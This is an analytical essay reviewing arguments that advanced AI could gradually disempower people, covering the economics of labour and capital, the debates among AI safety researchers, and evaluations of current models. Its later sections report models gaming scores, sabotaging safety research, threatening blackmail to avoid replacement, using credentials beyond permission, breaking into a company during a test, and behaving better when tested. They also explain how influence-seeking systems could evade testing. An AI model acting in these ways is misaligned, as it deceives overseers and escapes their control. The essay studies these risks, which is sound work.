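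Rich democracies would therefore enter the age of AI in a better position than most oil states were in. But Norway gets only about 30% of its public revenue from oil, against about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and it still needs its citizens' work. Nobody has yet observed a democracy that could do without both the work and the taxes of nearly all its people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes the breakdown of democratic institutions under advanced AI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very serious outcome.

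### Horses, robot companies and a superfluous public

Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1952 that "Labor will become less and less important", according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In 1983 he predicted that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would shrink, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

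Leontief's comparison of workers to horses already contains the economic premise of the gradual disempowerment argument, that machines can replace people altogether instead of moving them to other work. It leaves out the political step, in which people lose influence once their labor is no longer needed. Horses never had votes, property or a place in the army's chain of command, so their fate cannot show how people would lose these things. Leontief worried mainly about how people would get an income without wages.

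In *Robot* (1999), the source of Joy's passage about robot industries pricing people out of the means to live, Hans Moravec wrote that this would happen only in a completely free market. Governments could tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. He thought people's main job in the twenty-first century would be to keep these industries cooperative by passing laws that required it.

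Moravec described the loss of wages, the competition for resources and the usual remedy. But his remedy relies on a government that keeps serving people after they have stopped paying for it, and the leverage argument is largely about whether a government would do that.

Kaczynski came closest to answering that question. In his second case, an elite controls the large machines, though the average person may still control a car or a home computer. He says this resembles the present, except that better techniques give the elite more control over everyone else and the masses have become "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted one might look after them, give everyone a wholesome hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied, leaving people with the status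 of domestic animals.

Kaczynski deserves credit for the core of the leverage argument, because he stated both the premise that nobody needs human work and the step from there to a loss of power. But in his account, the outcome depends on the character of the elite. Drago and Laine think character matters much less, because they expect competition to put generous actors at a disadvantage. For example, a state that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens could fall behind states that did not. Drago and Laine also explain how governments come to need their people for taxes and armies, which is why evidence from oil states is relevant to their argument. Political scientists had developed this explanation decades earlier, but the older critics of technology had not used it.

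### Who would own the machines

Kaczynski's second case is close to what Davidson expects if nobody solves the problem of distribution. Davidson agrees that human wages would disappear, but he does not see why humanity as a whole would become poor, since people own the machines. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to owners of capital. If they do receive wages, competition among easily copied workers should push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax anything they earned beyond that. Davidson concludes that power would concentrate in the few people who own most of the capital.

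Beren Millidge had already argued against relying on ownership in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite. His main example is the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Because the new industries badly needed capital, the aristocracy should have been ideally placed to own the factories too, but within one or two centuries it had become minor or irrelevant.

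Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways, and much of the growth came from new firms that landowners did not own. Buying a share of everything would have been difficult, and still is, because index funds hold large established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from firms too new to be included. Landlords could charge tenant farmers nearly everything they could afford because they knew what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory there would earn, so industrialists kept much of the profit. Owners also have little control over managers who know far more than they do, and that gap in knowledge would be wider if the managers were AI systems.

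How quickly people would lose their share of wealth to AI-run entities depends on how much faster the entities' wealth grows. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and the entities own 1%. If the entities' wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster, with continuous compounding, they will own half of everything after about 46 years. If the difference is 2 points, it will take about 230 years, and if both grow at the same rate, the shares will not change.

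On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, about the case where returns do not differ. If AI does all the work and everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and today's shares of wealth never change. This would protect humanity's share but freeze inequality among people, since nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business.

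Human wealth might grow more slowly than that of AI-run entities because people have to live on part of their returns. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year and the AI-run entities spend nothing, the entities' wealth will match people's in about 153 years. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) had already predicted that firms which pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms with no effective owners.

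Millidge argues that if even 1% of value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share eventually shrinks towards nothing. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the leak. Suppose everyone's wealth earns the same return, but AI systems receive and reinvest 1% of the return on people's wealth. People's share would halve only after the economy had doubled 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10^30. If the leak were 50%, their share would halve after two doublings. Millidge thinks that established owners capture less than half of the value in real economies. However, most of the newcomers who capture the rest are other people.

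The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker because AI systems cannot own anything at present, whereas the industrialists who overtook the landlords could legally own their factories. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own property, since an owner could tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then never interfere. A commenter on Millidge's essay adds that the landlords had no industrialists working for them. People whose AI systems faithfully served them would be like aristocrats who had, along with their share of the capital, an equal share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

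Commenters also dispute the history. One says the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the survivors. Britain had a few hundred peers in 1707, while all of Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles later that century. Few of their descendants now live on rent from land.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts less weight on returns in his reply to Davidson. He says property rights exist only because a state enforces them, and an owner may have no real say over income that others collect in his name. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Kings once decided how to spend that money, but they no longer do. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed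 and later kings gave way partly because they remembered it.

Davidson asks why the state would matter more to owners than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf gave what is probably the best defence of the leverage argument in the exchange. A worker who loses his savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Wages limit how much harm a single theft or bad law can do. If everyone lived on capital, nobody would have that protection, and people could not strike to get their property back.

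Ownership would thus protect people only as long as governments respected it, and governments would no longer need most owners. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people end up without even a small rent from the machine economy. He says only that they would be very vulnerable. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that disempowerment would follow by default.

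### Could people accept a smaller share?

When *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, Matthew Barnett questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. He wrote that when the aristocracy declined, many aristocrats did not become worse off, and most other people gained. In his view, AI systems with their own goals could similarly trade with people to the benefit of both. They might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. People could let AI systems pursue their own aims, as parents let their children do when they grow up, as long as the systems acted peacefully and lawfully.

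Ian Turner asked what people could offer in trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they could offer their property, as retired people do when they live on their savings. He added that people wouldn't need to match the machines' power to be safe, since each of us is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined and the law still protects us from it.

Turner was not convinced. He asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also pointed out that if AI systems earned better returns than people, they would eventually own all the capital.

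The comparison with an individual in society omits one reason laws against theft and murder protect the weak, which is that nearly everyone else wants the same protection and could one day need it. AI systems might also want secure property, which would give them a reason to uphold the law in general, but they could uphold it among themselves without extending its protection to people.

Barnett's argument is strongest if people lose only their share of the economy, not their standard of living. Millidge also thinks that people might live far better than today's billionaires while their share shrank towards zero. A reader who cares about living standards and not about control could accept that. Duvenaud worries about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. In his example, a family that has opted out still lives in luxury on an acre of land,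 but others start to see this as selfish because the same acre could run millions of digital minds that they consider more deserving. By then the family would have no power to keep its land. Barnett's condition that the change stay lawful would have to hold when breaking the law was most profitable.

Duvenaud also replies to people who think that AI systems may deserve the future. People could keep control and still choose to hand over much of the universe to other minds. If they lost control first, the outcome would depend on competition, which might favour beings that merely grow fast. Caring about AI systems is therefore not in itself a reason to let people lose control, though this reply does not address the concern that people would selfishly refuse to share.

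### The labour figures so far

The labour share in the United States was falling before current AI systems existed. Workers in the nonfarm business sector received 53.8% of its output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Much of the decline came after 2000, and economists attribute it to various causes, including globalisation and the growth of dominant firms, so the decline is poor evidence that AI has begun to replace people. The labour share is also still far higher than the 10% in the example above, and a strike would still idle most of the country's capital.

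Firms have taken up AI quickly from a low base. In mid-2025 about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services, up from less than 4% in autumn 2023. The figure was much higher when the bureau later introduced a broader question. But a firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or asks a chatbot to draft its advertisements, so these surveys are a poor guide to how many workers firms could do without.

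*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study employment in occupations exposed to AI. Its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. This fits the prediction that firms will stop training people for work they expect to automate. It doesn't establish that AI caused the whole gap, because technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Employment is also only part of leverage, which depends too on how much employers and governments would lose if the people still in work went on strike.

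Drago and Laine suggest watching tax revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. They write that if these countries' tax mix came to resemble an oil state's, the intelligence curse would be taking hold.

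## Whether the goals of AI systems matter

The leverage argument holds regardless of what goals AI systems have. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, even if every AI system in the country is honest and obedient. Part II of Christiano's post, by contrast, describes AI systems that pursue influence for their own ends, and people who can't tell them apart from systems that are doing their jobs.

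### Influence-seeking as a by-product of training

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust it repeatedly and keep the adjustments that improve its score on a set of tasks. Christiano treats this as a search through possible policies, where a policy is a rule for deciding what to do in any situation. A long enough search should find policies that reflect a good understanding of the world and can pursue a goal as circumstances change.

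Nobody can tell from an AI system's training score what its goal is. As *What failure looks like* points out, a policy that seeks influence will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas its developers intend one specific goal. (Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would seek resources.) But training changes a policy gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal while it is still too simple to benefit from scheming. If its understanding of the goal was still slightly wrong when it became more sophisticated, training could raise its score either by correcting that understanding or by making the system slightly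 more inclined to seek influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

The obvious remedy, testing systems and keeping those that behave well, can fail because an influence-seeking system has a strong reason to behave well in a test. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems seek influence. The other 90 sometimes make innocent mistakes, so each has a 90% chance of passing, while the influence-seekers take more care and pass 99% of the time. After ten rounds, about 9 influence-seekers and 31 of the others remain, raising the influence-seekers' share from 10% to 22%. If the test instead caught half of the influence-seekers in each round, ten rounds would almost certainly remove them all.

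Testing AI systems helps only while the testers can tell when a system is deceiving them. Christiano expects people to lose that ability as AI improves. They would then have to automate the testing, and the automated testers would be produced by the same kind of training as the systems they test.

In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano explained why sensible people might let this happen. He compared AI systems to employees who care only about their next performance review, and imagined ten of them for every human being. They do plenty of useful work, but occasionally one of them fakes some figures. The employer responds by judging results over a month instead of a week. This works until the next fraud, when the employer lengthens the period again. Each repair deals with every problem seen so far, but the employees still care only about their reviews. The remaining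 danger is a fraud larger than any seen before, in which they take over the review process and give themselves perfect marks for ever.

The employees in this comparison start by pursuing a measure, as the systems in Part I do. They come to resemble the influence-seekers of Part II once controlling the measure becomes the surest way to score well. Christiano writes that there is no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

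The loss of control does not have to be violent. Besides the cascade of failures, Christiano describes armies and government departments so automated that one day a commander gives an order and nothing happens. He told Filan that his default picture was someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never have any effect, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

Christiano thinks the same pressure to seek influence would exist if engineers adjusted an entire automated company by trial and error and kept whatever worked. A company in Critch's production web could therefore seek influence even if none of its programs did so alone.

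### Wiener on purposes

Wiener's 1960 article contains the best-known older warning about the goals of machines. If people use a machine that they can't interrupt in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. His modern example was a machine that plans wars. If it learns from war games in which the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, it may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including national survival.

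Wiener's argument is very close to Part I of Christiano's post, but further from Part II than it looks. Wiener's machine pursues the purpose that people gave it, so the mistake is in the instructions, where a careful enough reader could find it. In Part II, the developers may have chosen a perfectly good training objective. Reading it more carefully wouldn't help, because training produces a system with some other goal, which satisfies the objective for as long as doing so serves that goal.

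Wiener came nearer to Christiano's Part II when he wrote about slavery. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. Many clever Greek slaves, he thought, must have ended up directing their less intelligent Roman masters. A slave has purposes of his own before anyone buys him, but Wiener doesn't explain how a machine would acquire any. Christiano's explanation is that people could create such purposes by accident, simply by rewarding good work.

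Ellul and Winner explained the loss of control without attributing goals to the technological system. In their accounts, only people have aims, such as managers, officials and engineers. Winner even reads *Frankenstein* this way, arguing that Victor Frankenstein's main fault was abandoning an unfinished creature without considering how it would live among people.

A reformer trying to dismantle one of Winner's systems would face habit, expense and the self-interest of its staff. These are serious obstacles, but unlike a habit, an influence-seeking AI system might adapt to each attempt to remove it. Clarke's discussion of the 2019 post relied on opposition from AI systems to explain why a loss of control would last, and Part II gives a reason to expect that opposition.

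### Does the gradual scenario need misaligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that AI systems will seek influence, so their argument holds even if the systems turn out to be docile. Without that assumption, the argument is much closer to Ellul's and has to rest on the claim that institutions will stop needing people.

Davidson doubts that the argument works without misaligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he says he has not heard a version that doesn't rely on misalignment, ends with everyone losing power rather than just most people, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. If AI systems were aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could have truthful, superhumanly intelligent advisers who would warn them that they were about to lose control. Davidson can't see why such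 a small group, with so much at stake, would fail to reach a deal. He guesses that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He does find one version distinctive, in which AI systems neither scheme for power nor faithfully serve people. He doubts that this would last, because millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while the gradual scenario played out. If they started out fairly well aligned, their research would improve their successors, which would then do better research still. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, which is the familiar takeover scenario, or they might not try very hard, which people would probably notice.

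The hopeful half of this forecast assumes that people would use the better-aligned systems. In Davidson's own, stronger version of the paper's case, most people don't want to. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who prefer flattery. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that return less than 1% of the value they create and divert the rest to their own ends. Governments can't agree to stop, because one country's AI could vouch for a rival's AI only after inspecting all its training data and code, and the rival suspects that the inspector would pass on its secrets. Solving the technical problem would not by itself end this situation.

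Kulveit replied that he and Davidson meant different things by alignment. He meant a system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks everyone could still lose control even if AI met that standard. He agreed that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

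Davidson answered that even by Kulveit's standard he would worry much less about the gradual scenario than about power-seeking AI. Another participant objected that AI meeting that standard presumably wouldn't seek power either, so Davidson had less reason to fear either danger. Davidson accepted the correction, so his comparison is between the two dangers overall and doesn't show that the gradual one would be small if AI met Kulveit's standard.

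### An obedient assistant for everyone

In a 2021 reply to Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Christiano argued that some of the machines in its stories must be misaligned. Suppose one company in the production web has an AI chief executive that really serves its shareholders. It may automate everything and reinvest nearly all the company's profits, but it would still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked for them. If it saw the whole economy heading towards their deaths, it would tell the board. Christiano asked which decision by such an executive would turn the company against its owners.

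Critch answered that the board itself would tell the executive to stop meeting with it. At first the two meet regularly to check that the executive's decisions still suit the board, but the meetings slow the company down. The executive warns that without them its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this. Christiano replied that an executive which keeps its board content from day to day, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a central example of misalignment.

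Part of this disagreement is over what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and used a calculation to show why tiny shortfalls matter. 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The calculation holds only if every error compounds and nobody corrects any. If a check restored full alignment after every thousand decisions, alignment would never fall below about 90%. So a great deal depends on how much work each check takes. A company could run a check that took a small team two days, but perhaps not one that took as much work as training the system.

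They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. By his estimate, someone who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is about a third. Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values was larger. In his view, a ruthless faction could make its country richer than its rivals, and those rivals would copy it before any leader saw a reason to negotiate. He put the chance of human extinction through such a race this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single AI power.

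Several people repeated Christiano's argument in response to the 2025 paper. They said that if AI systems faithfully served their users, each person could ask whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and refuse it if so. This would not require much cooperation, because shareholders, ministers and board members would only have to look after their own positions, as they do now. The critics admitted that most people might still end up with very little, but denied that everyone would.

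Kulveit gave his main answer in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 post about the replies he kept hearing. When he says that people will lose economic power, others tell him that the state will redistribute income. When he questions the state, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and when he questions culture, they point back to the economy or the state. AI researchers often add that aligned AI will solve the problem later. Kulveit replies that a large company or a government will probably have built that AI, and that it won't be a faithful representative "run in your garage". He adds that by then, weaker AI will already have reduced how much that institution needs people.

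In the debate on the paper, one participant imagined asking a wise and harmless AI assistant whether people are losing power. The assistant answers that they are and that the government needs massive reform. But it says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be against the law, and offers some help with mental health instead.

The example is a good reply to anyone who assumes that ordinary citizens will have AI systems on their side. It is less effective against the critics' claim about presidents and chief executives, who could demand better service. Kulveit answers that such people already serve their institutions more than they direct them, in return for money and status. That may be true of a prime minister bound by a party and a civil service, but it is harder to believe of a founder who controls his company's shares.

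*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* also suggests that researchers flinch from the argument because their careers and institutions depend on other ways of thinking about AI. One commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and move on. Either explanation might be correct, but neither is a reason to accept or reject the argument.

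Even people with faithful assistants have conflicting wishes. A shareholder may want to be secure in 20 years, but also want to keep her beliefs, avoid upsetting her colleagues and not think about the matter too hard. An assistant that respects these immediate wishes is obeying her, but she may still be ruined. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the assistant was misaligned, although Christiano seems to assume it does. One participant in the debate called this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't make them wiser. Developers could build assistants that put users' considered wishes ahead of their passing ones. But the developers would then decide which wishes count, and users who disliked the result could buy a more agreeable product.

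Christiano gives a partial answer in an earlier essay on whether people could match the strategies of misaligned AI. He argues that people who ignore good advice lose influence while those who take it keep theirs, so humanity suffers a one-time loss rather than a continuing one. This works for something like wealth, which people can protect separately, but not for a treaty. If half the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate an end to an arms race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

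Obedient systems could also fail together because they are bad at bargaining. For example, two governments might hand military decisions to AI systems that serve them loyally. Each system commits to automatic retaliation and sincerely advises its government that this is the safest course. A crisis then triggers both commitments before anyone can intervene. Critics reply that a system capable enough to run a country's defences should be able to forecast such a war. They would be right if AI systems became skilled at forecasting and negotiation as they gained their other abilities, but governments might trust a system because it does well at other tasks.

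A co-author of the paper conceded that AI systems which truly served people might find a way out of such traps, and said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. The argument from obedient assistants is strongest against the idea that everybody could drift into ruin without knowing it, because someone would ask and a truthful system would answer. It is much weaker if people know but can't agree on what to do, or if they prefer not to know.

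### How current models behave

Researchers can check whether training gives models aims that their developers didn't intend, and whether the developers can remove those aims. Nobody can yet observe an economy run by AI systems, whether obedient or not.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring of tasks instead of doing them. It did so in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set. When the evaluators asked o3 whether the user would have wanted this, it answered no. The model could therefore describe the user's intention and still pursue the score. Christiano made the same point to readers who thought the systems he described were too stupid to understand people. Wiener's example of a machine that pursues victory on points fits o3's behaviour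 even better.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that pursuing a score can lead to pursuing power, though the two aims are very different. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a higher score. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In a separate test, it tried to sabotage research on AI safety 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. The experiment supports Christiano's view that ordinary training can produce dangerous aims by accident. It also suggests that developers have more control over the result than he feared, at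 least in models they can still examine.

In reports called system cards, developers describe troubling behaviour in models that they went on to release. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a fictional test in which the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not measure how often this would happen in real workplaces.

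Reports from actual use mostly describe AI systems pursuing their tasks too aggressively. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes took risky steps without permission to finish a job, including sending emails and using login credentials it had not been given. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR's August 2026 account found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Breaking into a company for that purpose is dangerous, but it isn't obviously an attempt to gain long-term influence.

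Better behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from secretly acting against their instructions. The training cut the rate at which o3 did this from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect skill at noticing tests, which is the problem Christiano raised about selecting systems that seem nice.

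These findings look most like Davidson's middling misalignment. The models do a lot of useful work, usually as asked, but sometimes pursue a score or a finished task at the user's expense. It is still unknown whether this condition is as short-lived as he expects. Developers have reduced particular kinds of misbehaviour from one model to the next, but they have also given the models longer and more consequential jobs.

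A model could also disadvantage people without pursuing any goal. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), published in *PNAS*, Walter Laurito and colleagues, who include Kulveit, had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did, and the gap was widest for products. This difference suggests that the quality of the AI's writing doesn't fully explain the models' preference.

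There were few human judges, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A company that noticed the bias could measure and correct for it. If companies didn't notice, people who wrote their own job applications would lose out to people who paid for an AI to write theirs, even though no person or machine had set out to favour AI.

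## Different predictions and different remedies

Critics have long complained that theories of runaway technology treat the outcome as settled, leaving no room for people to notice a problem and correct it. If this complaint is fair and also applies to the recent arguments, it bears on the third question of the test, because a theory can't offer a useful remedy if it implies that nothing people do matters.

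### The charge of determinism

Zimmerman makes this charge against Ellul, whom he reads as saying that technology follows a fixed path towards less and less human freedom. He answers that even biological evolution depends on chance, and that people who have become cogs in a machine can always build a new machine. (Zimmerman also invests in technology companies, so the conclusion suits him.)

Neither point weakens the recent arguments much. Critch's stories begin with different inventions and reach the same outcome, so even if chance shapes the path, we can't infer much about the outcome. And people can build a new machine only while they still do the building. Zimmerman says that people decide what technology becomes because their "energies and ingenuity" go into making it. That would stop being true if AI systems took over research and engineering.

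Winner addressed the charge of determinism himself in *Autonomous Technology*. He reduced determinism to two hypotheses, that a society's technical base shapes every other part of its life and that new technology is the most important cause of social change. He thought both were too strong, and preferred to speak of drift. Engineers, firms and officials each choose deliberately and for narrow reasons, but the combined effects go beyond anything they foresaw. In a later essay he suggested that modern societies were sleepwalking, repeatedly committing themselves to arrangements whose terms they learned only afterwards.

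On this view, people have choices but seldom notice they are making them, so better knowledge could change the outcome. But it makes a weaker prediction, because a writer who says that societies drift can't also say where they will end up.

Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", a claim Ellul could have made. But they also think people can still intervene. Both claims can be true if, as Dafoe argues, competition puts those who hold out alone at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every firm might then still work, though a strict determinist would expect it to fail too.

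The charge is fairer when applied to Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that companies will build AI able to replace people in almost every role. Brynjolfsson thought societies could instead encourage AI that adds to human abilities. The 2025 paper mentions the difference between these two kinds of AI only as a question for later research.

### Readings that would count against the thesis

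If the outcome isn't settled, some evidence should be able to show that the forecast is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of human influence, but admit that many institutions have no outside standard to measure against.

One indicator for testing the gradual disempowerment thesis is AI's share of national output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. A low share today proves little, because AI can't yet do most jobs. If AI could do them and its share still stayed low for decades, that would be evidence against the thesis, because people would have kept their economic role despite being replaceable. A high share could be even stronger evidence against it if, for example, AI produced half of all output and governments still responded to voters as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will become less responsive to voters as AI's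 share grows.

National accounts traditionally divide income between labour and capital, without listing payments for AI separately. The 2025 revision of the international accounting standards recommends showing AI as a separate item within software. That would record how much firms invest in AI, but not how much AI produces.

It is unclear how to define what AI produces. Suppose a lawyer drafts one contract a day alone and ten with an AI system, but clients won't sign contracts the system drafts without her. Removing the system would eliminate nine of the ten contracts, while removing her would eliminate all ten, so by this measure AI accounts for 90% of the output and the lawyer for 100%. Statisticians could go by payments instead, but if competition among AI companies pushed the system's price down to a few pounds a day, its share would look negligible however much of the work it did.

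Another indicator is the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If AI came to decide as well as managers do, and firms that kept managers in charge still grew as fast as rivals that relied on AI, competition would be pushing people out less strongly than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

Surveys of AI adoption don't record who makes the decisions, and company records may not show it either. If a manager approves all 200 of an AI's recommendations, all 200 are recorded as her decisions, even if she didn't evaluate them. Researchers could learn more by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many she rejects. Airports already test their security staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

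The complexity of legislation is the easiest of the three to measure. In 2014 Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito published a method for scoring parts of the United States Code by their structure, their language and how often they cite one another. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. These regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 by 2020, nearly all of it without help from AI, so further growth would be weak evidence for the thesis.

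Complexity is also only a proxy for whether citizens can understand the law, which is what matters. A legislature could improve its score by passing short laws that leave the details to officials or their software. A better test would be to ask people questions about their own rights, with and without help from an AI system. If people still did as well unaided as they do now, even as governments used more AI, that would count against the forecast.

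All three indicators track what AI does more closely than what people can still achieve. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how well democratic procedures influence outcomes, which political scientists have tried to do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of rich people and organised interests. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. If Gilens and Page are right, citizens had less influence to lose than "fairly aligned" suggests.

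### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Kulveit and colleagues also want AI companies to monitor how their systems influence users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for consumers' conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might let Claude make decisions in many parts of their life.

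AI models sorted 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and rated the relevant ones on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

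The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

Signs of actual harm were less common. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways they appeared to regret. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

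The measurements are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated as moderate would still be within one level. The researchers looked only at conversations with Claude, and they saw each one in isolation. They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential had become more common, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

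We would learn little about whole societies even from perfect measurements. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment deliberately excludes how much power someone has, and they say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. A whole population could therefore have accurate beliefs and act on its own values while having no say over its government or economy. The study also has no comparison group. People took bad advice from friends and astrologers before chatbots existed, and we don't know whether Claude's users take it more often than they would without Claude.

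Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two kinds of disempowerment. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it, and if the AI distorts its users' judgment, a growing share of the economy's work will reflect values that aren't theirs. This is possible, but the study found the least distortion in software development, where AI does a lot of commercial work, and the most in private life.

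Users' ratings are more relevant to the argument about culture. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that trained its models on approval alone could therefore end up selling more of what harms its customers, as in Davidson's story about flattering assistants. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and it neither favoured nor discouraged the disempowering answers much. Developers evidently don't have to build their users' preferences into their models unchanged.

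### If adoption is slow

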